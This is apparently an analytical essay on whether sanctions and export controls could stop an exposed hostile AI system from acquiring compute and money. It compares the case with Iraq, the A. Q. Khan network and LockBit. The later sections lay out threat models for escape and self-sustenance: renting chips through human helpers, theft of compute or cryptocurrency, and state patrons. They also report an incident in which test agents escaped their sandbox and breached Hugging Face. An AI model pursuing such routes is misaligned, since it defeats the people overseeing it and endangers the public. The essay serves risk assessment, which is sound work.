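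Money leaked while suspect goods did not partly because the Security Council members who supervised the sanctions acted by unanimous consent. The United States and Britain could therefore hold up hundreds of import contracts that they suspected of supplying dual-use goods. Investigations of oil smuggling also needed everyone's approval, so once Syria was on the Council, it could block any inquiry into the oil that Iraq was thought to be sending through a pipeline to the Syrian coast. Syria claimed that the pipeline was only being tested.

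Governments other than Syria's also allowed Iraq's oil sales. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2005) describes evidence that the United States and other UN members acquiesced in Iraq's open sales to four neighbours, two of which, Jordan and Turkey, were American allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) notes that several investigations questioned why members of the sanctions committee, including the United States, had not stopped these sales in ten years.

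People still dispute why Iraq's weapons programmes stayed shut. George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that sanctions had worked, by limiting Iraq's revenue and keeping military goods out. Others give more credit to the UN inspectors, who destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal and equipment after 1991, or to the four days of American and British bombing in December 1998. Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Saddam chose to give up the programmes because he wanted the sanctions lifted, and hoped to recover the capability afterwards.

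Iraq did not restart the programmes from 1999 to 2002, although the inspectors had left and the economy had largely recovered, so neither inspections nor a lack of money can explain this. The remaining explanations are the blocked contracts, the damage already done, and Saddam's wish to escape sanctions without provoking another attack. Iraq could get some forbidden military goods when it tried, such as the missile engines, which suggests that it chose not to restart the programmes.

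If Saddam's own choice was the main cause, Iraq is poor evidence that controls can shut out a determined buyer. The sanctions would then have worked by giving him something to lose, which only works on a target that cares about losing it. Iraq does show that an exposed state can have billions of dollars in illicit income and still not acquire the weapons its enemies fear most.

### The Khan network: closed, but too late for some customers

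Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He mainly sold gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attribute his network's long success to weak export controls and the recruitment of suppliers. The network included engineers in Europe and South Africa, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya.

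The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who supplied the network, had worked for the CIA since at least 2000, according to a Swiss magistrate's report described by The Express Tribune. The network still kept trading for about three more years. It was exposed in late 2003, when officials seized nuclear equipment from a ship in an Italian port, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

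The network's trade then seems to have stopped. Agence France-Presse reported on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, which found that investigators were confident the network's known members had left the business. They were less sure about its hidden parts, and the study warned that some associates had escaped attention and could resume after lying low. *The nuclear black market*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that a network trafficking in nuclear expertise and materials still flourished. Both can be true if Khan's own operation ended while other traders carried on.

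Punishment can't explain why Khan's operation stopped, because its members received so little. Two years after President Bush declared the network broken, most of Khan's accomplices were free, according to Butler, Salama and Spector (2006). According to a Los Angeles Times opinion article (2011), Malaysia arrested the logistics chief, B. S. A. Tahir, but never charged him and released him in 2008. The article also reports that Malaysia refused to let him testify in Germany and South Africa, where four members received light or suspended sentences. Its writer, who has published a book on the network, accuses the US government of a four-year campaign to stop the Swiss investigation of the Tinners. In Germany, the trial of Gotthard Lerch, whom many regarded as Khan's main European contact, collapsed after the judge accused prosecutors of misconduct (American RadioWorks). By September 2011, nobody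 associated with the network was in prison, Time (2011) reported.

Khan's suppliers could no longer trade unnoticed. Centrifuge parts have few ordinary buyers, so an order to a company that every intelligence service knows about is conspicuous. A smuggler of common chips can hide among thousands of lawful distributors, but there were too few centrifuge dealers to provide similar cover. Khan lost his freedom to operate when Pakistan confined him to his home, although it never put him on trial.

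Closing Khan's network did much less to its customers. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States. Iran kept the capability to enrich uranium, which RUSI's *The Khan network* identifies as a cause of alarm. North Korea's enrichment programme eventually helped it to build weapons with greater explosive yields, according to The Dispatch (2021). A customer that has a design and working machines, and can make more of them, needs far less from abroad. The United States led a coalition to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt controls against nuclear trafficking, but these measures could not recover what Khan had already delivered.

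### LockBit: back online but short of partners

LockBit holds no territory and operates through computers, so it is the closest of the three cases to an actor that exists only online. It rents out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Partners called affiliates carry out the attacks and keep 80% of each ransom, and LockBit takes 20%, according to the security company Trend Micro. The group also runs a leak site, where it threatens to publish the data of victims who refuse to pay.

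In February 2024, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over LockBit's sites in Operation Cronos. They arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts (National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*). They also seized more than 7,000 keys that could unlock victims' files, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*. LockBit was back online at a new address within days.

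In 2024 LockBit carried out more attacks than the year before, according to research cited in TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*, and its share of all ransomware attacks fell only from 26% to 20%. But payments to the group fell by 79% in the second half of the year. Some of the attacks were probably not real. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* found that LockBit used its new leak site to list old victims and claim attacks carried out with other groups' software.

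| Measure | Before the operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 69 by May 2024 |
| Ransom income | over $120 million since 2019 | about $2.7 million in just over four months, on one panel |
| Share of all victims posted on leak sites | 20–30% | 8% in early 2026, then lower |
| Share of its victims in the United States | over 50% | 21% in early 2026 |

GBHackers (2024), a trade site that reported the police findings, is the source for the fall in affiliates, and Krebs on Security is the source for the earlier income. The later income is unusually well documented because somebody hacked LockBit in May 2025 and published the database of the panel affiliates used to run their attacks. The database covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* counted 75 administrators and affiliates in it.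 Gen Digital, another security company, found 246 victims, of whom 208 entered negotiations and 19 paid. LockBit's 20% share of the ransoms was about $530,000.

Ransoms on the panel averaged roughly $0.6 million a month, compared with at least $2.3 million a month between 2019 and the operation. The actual drop may be smaller. *LockBit panel data leak shows Chinese orgs among the most targeted* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that researchers who analysed the leak think the database belonged to a "Lite" panel, so more experienced affiliates may have worked elsewhere.

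LockBit would have lost some income without the police operation. Payments to all ransomware groups fell 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Ransomware payment value fell over 30% in 2024*. If LockBit had followed the market, it would have kept 65% of its income. It kept about 21%, so a rough leakage rate is 21 ÷ 65, or about a third. The two percentages cover different periods, and the market's fall includes LockBit's losses, so the true rate could be lower.

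In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named and sanctioned LockBit's leader, who lives in Russia (UK government's *UK and allies sanction prolific cyber hacker* (2024)). Arete, a firm that helps companies respond to attacks, expects the sanctions to deter payment because victims who pay him now risk breaking American law. This can limit an exposed extortionist like LockBit, which needs victims to agree to pay, but not North Korea's hackers, who steal tokens without anyone's consent.

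LockBit has tried to return twice. It announced version 4.0 of its software in December 2024, but was quiet for most of 2025 and fell from first to 35th place in the ranking in Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*. In September 2025 it launched version 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that LockBit then posted 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any group, though it cautions that some claims may be recycled or fictional. Far fewer of the victims were American, which could mean that LockBit was avoiding the countries that pursue it hardest. It posted fewer victims in each later quarter and was out of the top ten by the third (Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026)).

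Shelter in Russia has kept LockBit's leader free but has not saved his business. His affiliates had other groups to join. Many went to RansomHub, which appeared in the same month as the police operation, according to Tech Monitor. Researchers cited by Help Net Security think affiliates who had settled elsewhere may have declined to come back. Police had also been inside LockBit's systems, which gave every affiliate a reason to distrust it. Customers of the Russian exchange Garantex, by contrast, moved to Grinex, a successor that Garantex's staff had built.

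LockBit's decline did not shrink the ransomware trade as a whole. Groups claimed a record 2,830 victims under 117 brands in the third quarter of 2026, and another 1,122 in November (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November*, 2026). Income has not kept pace. Payments totaled about $820 million in 2025, even though claimed attacks rose by about half (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). Still, an affiliate who moved to another group could keep earning after LockBit faded, so whether exposure worked depends on whether the threat was the group or its members.

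### What large collections of cases find

Databases of sanctions reduce the selection problem because they include obscure episodes as well as famous ones. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) covered sanctions from 1950 to 2016. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Trade sanctions reduced trade between the imposing countries and their targets. Complete bans reduced it most, but the results varied a good deal from case to case.

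Bilateral trade results describe only one pair of countries at a time. Direct coalition exports of high priority goods to Russia nearly disappeared, but Russia still obtained most of these goods elsewhere. Judging what an exposed actor acquires requires estimating its supplies from all sources, which is much harder.

Other researchers count how often sanctions succeed, meaning that the target changed its policy. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) rates 34% of 204 episodes as at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mostly because he thought force or other causes explained the rest. Neither count measures leakage. North Korea has held out for twenty years with a fraction of its former exports, while another target might give way although most of its imports still arrive.

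Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) separates third countries that trade with a sanctioned state for profit from those that give it aid for political reasons. Early found that American sanctions were less likely to succeed when other states traded heavily with the target, and that these states often included American allies. Jordan's and Turkey's purchases of Iraqi oil fit that finding.

Databases of sanctions episodes may over-represent stubborn targets, because the governments that fear sanctions most may give way at the threat alone. Nearly all the recorded targets are also states. Gangs and trading networks rarely appear, although they may be the most likely to fail to keep acquiring assets.

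### What lasting evaders have in common

The actors that lasted tended to have their own territory, a patron willing to shelter or supply them, and many interchangeable suppliers, and the goods they bought tended to be hard to tell from ordinary trade.

| Actor and what it wanted | Territory | Patron | Interchangeable suppliers | Goods that blend in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: components | Yes | China | Many | Mostly | Large supply at higher prices |
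| North Korea: income and fuel | Yes | China, later Russia | Few | Partly | Much reduced, then recovering |
| Iraq: oil income | Yes | Several neighbours | Several buyers | Yes | About $11 billion |
| Iraq: banned weapons | Yes | None | Few | Partly | Programmes not rebuilt |
| Khan network: customers and parts | Pakistan, until 2004 | Lost in 2004 | Few | No | Trade apparently ended |
| LockBit: affiliates and ransoms | None, but leader in Russia | Russian tolerance | Many, but they left | No | Income fell by about four fifths |

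Territory is not enough to keep acquiring assets, since Iraq had it throughout the sanctions. It matters mainly because it lets a state store goods, run factories and offer things such as oil or shells in return. A patron seems to matter more. North Korea has few suppliers and little that the world wants, and it has lasted largely because China and Russia have allowed it to.

Interchangeable partners can also work against an exposed actor, as in the case of LockBit, whose affiliates could switch to another ransomware group. Russia can replace a distributor that stops selling to it because others will still accept its money. Having many potential partners helps an actor only if they still want to deal with it after exposure.

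The four conditions tend to occur together, and half a dozen cases are too few to show how much each one adds. The cases do rule out the strong version of the first premise. An exposed actor with a patron and ordinary-looking purchases can keep acquiring for years, but an actor without them may lose most of its access within months, even when nobody catches its leader.

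## Does what holds for sanctioned states hold for an exposed AI system?

Premise 2 of the argument about hostile AI assumes that a capable AI system, once people had identified it as a threat, could keep acquiring assets at least as well as the actors in these cases. Those actors fared very differently from one another. Russia still gets a large share of the war-critical goods it wants, while LockBit lost most of its income after the police operation. As far as is publicly known, nobody has had to cut off an AI system that was running on its own outside its developer's control, so the comparison can rest only on the features that helped or hurt the other actors.

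### Eight features

| Feature | Sanctioned state | Criminal network | AI system known to be hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Its own land, ports and factories | None, though leaders may live in a tolerant country | None |
| Patrons | Often one or two powerful ones | Sometimes a state that declines to make arrests | None at first; a state or a rich individual might take it in |
| Legal identity | Government, banks and ships under its own name | Members are real people who can sign contracts | None of its own |
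| Customers and suppliers who gain | Many, some of them openly | Affiliates, brokers, money launderers | Anyone who sells computing power without knowing or caring who is buying |
| Patience | Decades | Months or years, because members need income | A stored copy can wait, but newer systems overtake it |
| Skill | Uneven, but it can hire experts | High in a few specialities | Potentially high in many fields, and the same in every copy |
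| Workers | Millions | Dozens to a few hundred | As many copies as its hardware can run |
| Dependence on hardware in other people's buildings | Low | Moderate; it can move its servers | Almost complete |

The actors that lasted tended to have territory, a patron, many interchangeable suppliers and purchases that looked ordinary. An exposed AI system could choose among the many companies that rent out computing power, and one customer's rental looks much like another's. It would have no territory and, at first, no patron, which makes it more like LockBit than like Russia or North Korea. Its one advantage over LockBit would be that its copies can't take their work to a rival gang, as LockBit's affiliates did.

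An exposed AI system's weakest point is its hardware. When Russia runs short of chips, it makes fewer missiles but keeps functioning, whereas an AI system cannot run without processors. A stored copy could start again later. The processors are in a building whose owner pays for the electricity and can turn it off. Anyone who finds the system can therefore press the owner to shut it down, unless the machines are in a country that shelters it, much as smuggled chips in China are out of American reach.

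Lacking a legal identity would make it harder for an AI system to trade, but also harder for governments to sanction it. A government can sign contracts and run banks in its own name, whereas an AI system would need people to act for it, or false identities like those of North Korea's IT workers, and would find it hard to deal with careful suppliers. But financial sanctions work by naming people and organisations, and banks check their customers against the list. An AI system's name would match no customer, so investigators would have to find each account and each helper separately.

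Waiting helps an exposed AI system less than it might seem to. A stored copy costs almost nothing to keep and does not age, so it could in principle wait longer than North Korea has. But a system that hid for two years would probably find that newer ones were well ahead of it, and that some of them were working for the people trying to find it. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that an escaped system has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and large purchases make the system easier to notice, and while it hides it does not catch up with its rivals. A reader objected that companies often keep their training runs secret, and the essay's author replied that the data centre provider presumably knows who the customer is.

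An AI system could have far more workers than a gang. Hjalmar Wijk, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made a rough calculation in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts. He imagined a model of about ten trillion parameters spread over 20 machines with eight H100 chips each, and estimated that the connections between the machines would allow about 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. He thought the set-up would probably work but called it borderline. If one agent needs 50 tokens a second, which is an invented figure, those 160 chips could run 300 agents at once. MSMT counted 1,450 to 3,200 North Korean IT workers, and matching that number would take about 800 to 1,700 chips.

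Skill probably matters less for buying things than for stealing them. Khan's engineers and LockBit's programmers were skilled but still lost their customers and partners, because others no longer wanted or dared to deal with them. North Korea's hackers need nobody's agreement to take cryptocurrency, so how much they get depends more directly on their skill.

### The case for the premise

METR made the best-known version of this case in 2024. In its threat model of rogue AI agents, it found no decisive barrier to their acquiring money and computing power. Wijk argued similarly on the forum. He wrote that agents with money would still have to obtain chips, set them up and maintain them (unless they rent), and avoid the people trying to find them and shut them down. He thought this was challenging but didn't require superhuman ability. He argued that powerful chips were spread around the world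 untracked, and that many suppliers asked customers for hardly any identification. If the United States and its allies began to confiscate chips or buy them up, he thought other countries might adopt laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers who disliked the strict ones. He also pointed to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate completely even with great resources.

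Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that a system would need to be only a decent software engineer to sustain itself in this way. He also expected such systems to have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has had before.

Wijk's conclusion was more modest than METR's phrase "no decisive barrier" might suggest. He argued that systems of roughly human ability, in a world like the present one, might be difficult to shut down entirely. He did not claim that rogue agents could get 5% of the world's chips or compete with a well-funded lawful company. He expected the world to be able to shut them out of most of the supply, and expected their position to worsen as manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. An actor can survive and still lose most of its access, much as LockBit was back online within days but lost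 about four fifths of its income.

Results from tests of real systems have come closer to supporting the METR view, though from a low starting point. Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities a system would need to spread on its own. It would have to obtain resources, copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start running on new computers, and stay there. The five leading models they tested succeeded on many of the components and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat.

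METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a later and better-informed assessment. It examines whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. It expected that agents would be able to make them substantially more robust within months.

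METR's report is stronger evidence than a forum argument because the companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. But any of the companies could have left the exercise without explanation, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR's question is also narrower than premise 2. The report looks at how well a group of agents that nobody knows about could stand up to a company's security and monitoring, while premise 2 is about an exposed system that can keep buying things after governments have told everyone not to sell to it.

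### Is it easier to stop the money or the computing power?

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, was the main sceptic in the forum debate (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*). He thought rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade detection. They would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. He made an exception for superintelligent systems, which he thought could manage all of it.

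When Greenblatt pointed to the vast supply of labour, Ngo answered that more labour also makes agents easier to detect and shut down. He expected that if the agents earned money by crime and used it to pay for computing power legitimately, the crime would be hard to prevent but the payments would be fairly easy to block.

Greenblatt was unsure that the second step was easy to stop. He guessed that a very large model, in compressed form, might fit on 8 to 12 machines with eight H100s each. To close the lawful route, governments would have to control who buys or rents that much hardware, which he thought could be quite difficult. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is far from doing this, since its limit of about 750 H100s is about eight times Greenblatt's upper figure of 96. That rule is meant to limit Chinese AI development, and Ngo could reply that governments would write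 a different rule for a different threat. But a rule strict enough to catch 96 chips would also apply to many universities and small companies.

The cases support Ngo well on crime, since North Korea's hackers robbed Binance years after they were exposed. Defenders froze nearly half of the money, so even crime can be partly stopped, though stopping it in full is hard.

The evidence on computing power is harder to interpret. Several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips seem to show that people who are willing to pay for computing power can usually get it, but the buyers could install the chips in their own buildings, in a country where reselling them is legal. An AI system would have neither advantage, so it could buy smuggled chips and still have nowhere safe to run them. Ordinary rental may be enough for the few hundred or few thousand chips in the calculations above, but the cases provide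 little evidence on whether an exposed AI system could keep renting, because nobody has tried to keep one particular customer out of the whole rental market.

Competition makes it difficult for an exposed system to avoid crime by selling its work honestly. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, and lawful companies charge $1.10 for the work an AI model does on it in that hour. An exposed system paying a 50% premium, the lower end of the usual range for smuggled chips, would spend $1.50 to earn $1.10. It could avoid the loss by posing as a human and charging a human wage, for as long as employers pay humans more than machines for the same work. Otherwise it would have to steal. Controls and competition together therefore push the system towards fraud and theft, which is also where Ngo expects controls to be weakest.

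Donald Hobson, another participant, suggested that a rogue system could steal computing power directly, and that one good enough at hacking might end up with more than the AI companies have. Like cryptocurrency theft, this wouldn't require a supplier's consent. But stolen computing power is harder to keep than stolen bitcoin, because the owner still has the machine, can turn it off, and tends to notice heavy use. A system that relied on theft would have to keep replacing what owners took back.

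Ngo doubts that the agents could grow large, and Wijk agrees that the world could limit their scale. They disagree mainly about how much a small operation would matter and how much effort governments would make to stop it. Neither had data, and both were writing before the incidents of 2026.

### Who would deal with a hostile AI system?

China sells machine tools to Russia at nearly four times the normal price, and its government has political reasons to let the trade continue. An AI system that threatened people in general might find no one with a comparable interest in supplying it. Many Chinese and Turkish banks had no hostility towards Russia but still backed away in early 2024, when dealing with it became risky. Most of LockBit's affiliates, who were already criminals, did not return after police disrupted the group. People would probably be even more likely to refuse to deal with an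 AI system that might kill them.

Suppliers can refuse an AI system only if they know it is the customer. It could act through people, some of whom might never learn who they were working for, while others might know and not mind. The managers of a cloud company could also argue, as THORChain's co-founder did about the Binance thieves, that a suspicious customer would just go elsewhere if refused.

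This reply works best for small purchases. A helper might well rent a few machines for a stranger. But a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars involves lawyers, electricity suppliers and a manufacturer that wants to know where its chips are going, and at least some of them will ask questions. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases suggest that large purchases can evade controls for a year or more, but those behind them were known businesses with a history in the trade.

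A state might also shelter the system knowingly. Russia tolerates LockBit's leader, who causes it little trouble, and it helped North Korea when Russia needed artillery shells. An AI system could do research, hacking or military planning for a government. This is probably the most serious way premise 2 could come true, since a patron would supply territory, electricity and legal cover together.

An AI system hosted by a government would also be closer to an asset of that state than to an independent actor, provided the government owned the machines it ran on and could really switch them off. China can send North Korean workers home whenever it likes, and has done so. The host would have even more power over the system than China has over those workers. Other countries would then be trying to control the state, and the record of Russia and North Korea would apply directly. If the host was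 wrong about being able to switch the machines off, it would be taking a risk that no patron of a gang or a sanctioned government has ever had to accept. A sensible government might refuse for that reason, but one that was losing a war or falling behind a rival might accept the risk.

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* takes the idea of a patron further. It argues that an escaped system would lose out to one that never escaped but pretended to share human aims and joined forces with the ambitious owner of an AI company. That system would have all the computing power it wanted, but the arrangement would last only while other people believed the system was safe, so it would not be an exposed actor. If the essay is right, a system that stays hidden is better placed than an exposed one, which supports the rival inference that a hostile AI must get what it needs before exposure.

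### Controls that governments have never used at full strength

Governments have limited their enforcement in every case against a state, whether to keep oil flowing, spare their allies or avoid a war. No navy has entered a Chinese port to seize a ship carrying North Korean coal, because a clash with China would probably do far more damage than the coal is worth. The leakage rates for Russia and North Korea therefore measure what gets through when the governments enforcing the controls also want cheap oil and peace with China.

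On one view, the record for states overstates what an exposed AI system could get, perhaps by a lot. An AI system supplies no oil that voters would miss. At first it would also have no army, so governments could seize the machines it used without starting a war with it. Nobody would object to freezing its money.

Governments might hold back against an AI system too, though for partly different reasons. To keep one hidden customer away from computing power, they would have to inspect many honest ones. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who argued against Ngo in the debate, accepted that a real defence would slow rogue agents a lot, but doubted that people would mount one in time. He argued that most AI development is useful and that rules against rogue agents would hinder all of it. He also doubted that identity checks at cloud companies would be enough against a system that hid on ordinary computers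 with help from a few people. If the machines were in China or Russia, governments would again fear war.

Ngo replied that agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing power would in effect be large criminal organisations, which governments have many ways to find. He added that a world able to pause AI development could easily hold back rogue agents as well. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, at about 60%, but was not comfortable with that much uncertainty. He also worried that powerful systems at large might make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20% less likely to work, partly because a slowdown would give the systems a chance to catch up. He offered both percentages as guesses.

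The two sides are partly assuming different levels of alarm. Before a disaster, Segerie's doubts seem well founded, since governments rarely impose costly checks on an entire industry over a threat few people have seen. After a disaster, they might do things that nobody has tried against Russia or North Korea. Premise 2 is about a system that people have identified as a threat, which favours Ngo, but governments would not make the same effort if only a few specialists had identified it as they would if everyone had.

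### When developers found their own agents acting without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents in a security test had got out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed large training runs. OpenAI took its first containment measures within about a day of the alert that led to the discovery.

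This is about the easiest case possible, because OpenAI operated the computers on which the agents ran, held their weights and could read their reasoning afterwards. It needed no court order, foreign government or supplier's cooperation. The agents were also mostly trying to get answers to their test questions, so the incident reveals little about a system that had prepared for people to act against it. If a system had spread elsewhere, authorities would first have to find the copies and then persuade or force the owners of the machines to cooperate.

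Even so, OpenAI took far longer to understand the problem than to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a security test, but OpenAI's technical report says the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The company cleaned up the affected service in early July, and agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

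Wijk and Greenblatt, who had argued with Ngo on the forum, later examined the agents' behaviour first-hand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they and a METR colleague, Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

OpenAI expects many models outside the company, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If agents running on an open model did something similar, no company could quarantine the weights, because anyone can download and keep them. Stopping the agents would depend on the owners of the machines they were using.

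## How much leakage would be enough

The third premise of the argument about hostile AI is that the assets the AI could still acquire despite sanctions and export controls would be enough for its aims. An exposed actor might want to stay in operation, to grow, or to keep pace with rivals who buy freely. A small amount of leakage can be plenty to stay in operation but far too little to keep pace with those rivals.

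A rogue system may need very few chips to stay in operation. One with as many workers as North Korea's IT force would need perhaps 800 to 1,700, less than 0.01% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the world had bought by the end of 2025. It could grow by adding to its own stock, whatever other buyers did. Keeping pace with them would require holding its share of the world's total, which is much harder when that total multiplies every year.

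### A simple model of an actor's share

Suppose an actor holds a share f of the world's AI chips on the day it is exposed, and had been buying the same share of new supply. Suppose also that the world's stock grows by a factor of G each year and that chips do not wear out. The leakage rate L is the fraction of the actor's purchases that still arrives after exposure.

If the world's stock is 1 at exposure, it is G^t after t years, and G^t − 1 of that is new. Without controls the actor would have bought f × (G^t − 1) of the new chips, but it gets only L times that. Adding the f it already had and dividing by G^t gives:

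share after t years = f × [L + (1 − L)/G^t]

The second term shrinks every year, so the share falls towards f × L.

With f = 1%, G = 3 and L = 30%, an actor in a world of 20 million chips starts with 200,000. A year later the world has 60 million. The actor would normally have bought 400,000 of the 40 million new chips but gets 120,000, so it holds 320,000, or 0.53%. After two years it holds 680,000 out of 180 million, or 0.38%. Its stock has more than tripled, but its share has fallen by over 60%.

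### How fast the world's stock is growing

The most recent estimate of G is 2.6, from Li's analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2025, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

Earlier estimates were higher. In January 2026 Epoch AI put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled during 2025. Growth has slowed because, according to Epoch AI, the chips sold each quarter have added only about 2.5 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, down from roughly six times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will also settle at about 2.5 times a year.

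| | G = 3 | G = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share after one year | 0.53% | 0.57% |
| Share after two years | 0.38% | 0.40% |
| Share after three years | 0.33% | 0.34% |
| Share in the long run | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Actor's own stock after two years | 3.4 times | 2.7 times |

The lower figure hardly helps the actor. G determines only how quickly the actor's share approaches f × L, and the gap halves each time the world's stock doubles, about every nine months at the current rate. A slump in investment would help more. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the actor would still have 0.61% after two years. Epoch AI thinks the largest developers can't keep up their recent growth for long unless AI transforms the economy, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

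H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a system that wants to run many copies of itself may care more about how many requests its chips can serve at once. On an Epoch AI index of that capacity, the world's stock grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year. With G = 4.6, the actor's share is 0.33% after two years.

The type of chip may matter more. Nvidia's recent GB300 scores eight times as high on the index as the older H200. An actor that gets 30% of its usual number of chips, but as H200s instead of GB300s, receives less than 4% of the capacity it would have bought (30 ÷ 8 = 3.75%). The gap in practice could be much smaller, because the index measures potential performance, and the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output in a test with the open Chinese model Kimi K3.

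### Rivals that grow faster than the world

The leading AI companies have been buying faster than the average buyer. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. A rival that quadruples its stock every year has 16 times as much after two years. The actor in the example has 3.4 times as much, so it has shrunk to about a fifth of its former size relative to that rival. An actor under no controls would also have fallen behind, because the world's stock triples each year and growing at that rate would give it only nine times its original stock. To match the rival's growth, the actor in the example would need a leakage rate above 100%, which means buying more than it would have bought as an ordinary customer.

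An actor's computing power cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than the world.

Smuggled chips have helped Chinese companies grow, but not keep pace with American ones. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's share includes chips it makes itself, and smuggled chips account for roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Controls explain only part of the gap, since American companies also spend far more.

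### What a price premium does to the numbers

An actor with a fixed budget can lose most of its supply to higher prices even if sellers will provide any amount. If the premium is p, each dollar buys 1/(1 + p) of the usual quantity. At the 300% premium that Russia paid for Chinese high-priority goods in 2025, a dollar buys a quarter as much. In the model, L is then at most 25%, and with G = 2.6 the actor's share falls to 0.36% after two years.

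The actor gets the smaller of what smugglers can deliver and what it can afford, so the effects of shortage and price do not multiply. If smugglers can deliver 30% of what the actor wants, but the actor can afford only 25%, it gets 25%.

A premium on chips raises the total cost of a data centre by a smaller percentage, because servers, networks and buildings also cost a lot, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes. If chips were half the total cost, which is an invented figure, a 300% premium on them would multiply the total by 2.5, and a fixed budget would buy 40% as much computing power.

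Cheaper technology slowly offsets the premium. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a fixed budget spent at four times the normal price would buy as much computing power after about five years as it would have bought at the normal price on the day of exposure. Rivals benefit from the same improvement, so it helps an actor that needs a certain amount of computing power but not one that needs a certain share of the total.

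### Aims that need a fixed amount

The best objection to measuring shares is that many dangerous things take a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at the same time. One such run would need tens of thousands of chips, and that number does not rise when other people buy more. An actor that only wants a model of that quality could still train one after its share collapsed, as long as it had that many chips.

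The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone is working against the actor. Training a model of a given quality is a fixed task, but breaking into a company's network can get harder, because the company can use newer AI systems to find and repair its weaknesses. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so an actor that has to match the best defenders needs an amount of computing power that grows faster than the world's stock.

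Better software also makes old chips do more. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the low end, an actor that acquired no new chips could do nine times as much of the same work after a year. Epoch AI's researchers expect smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones soon.

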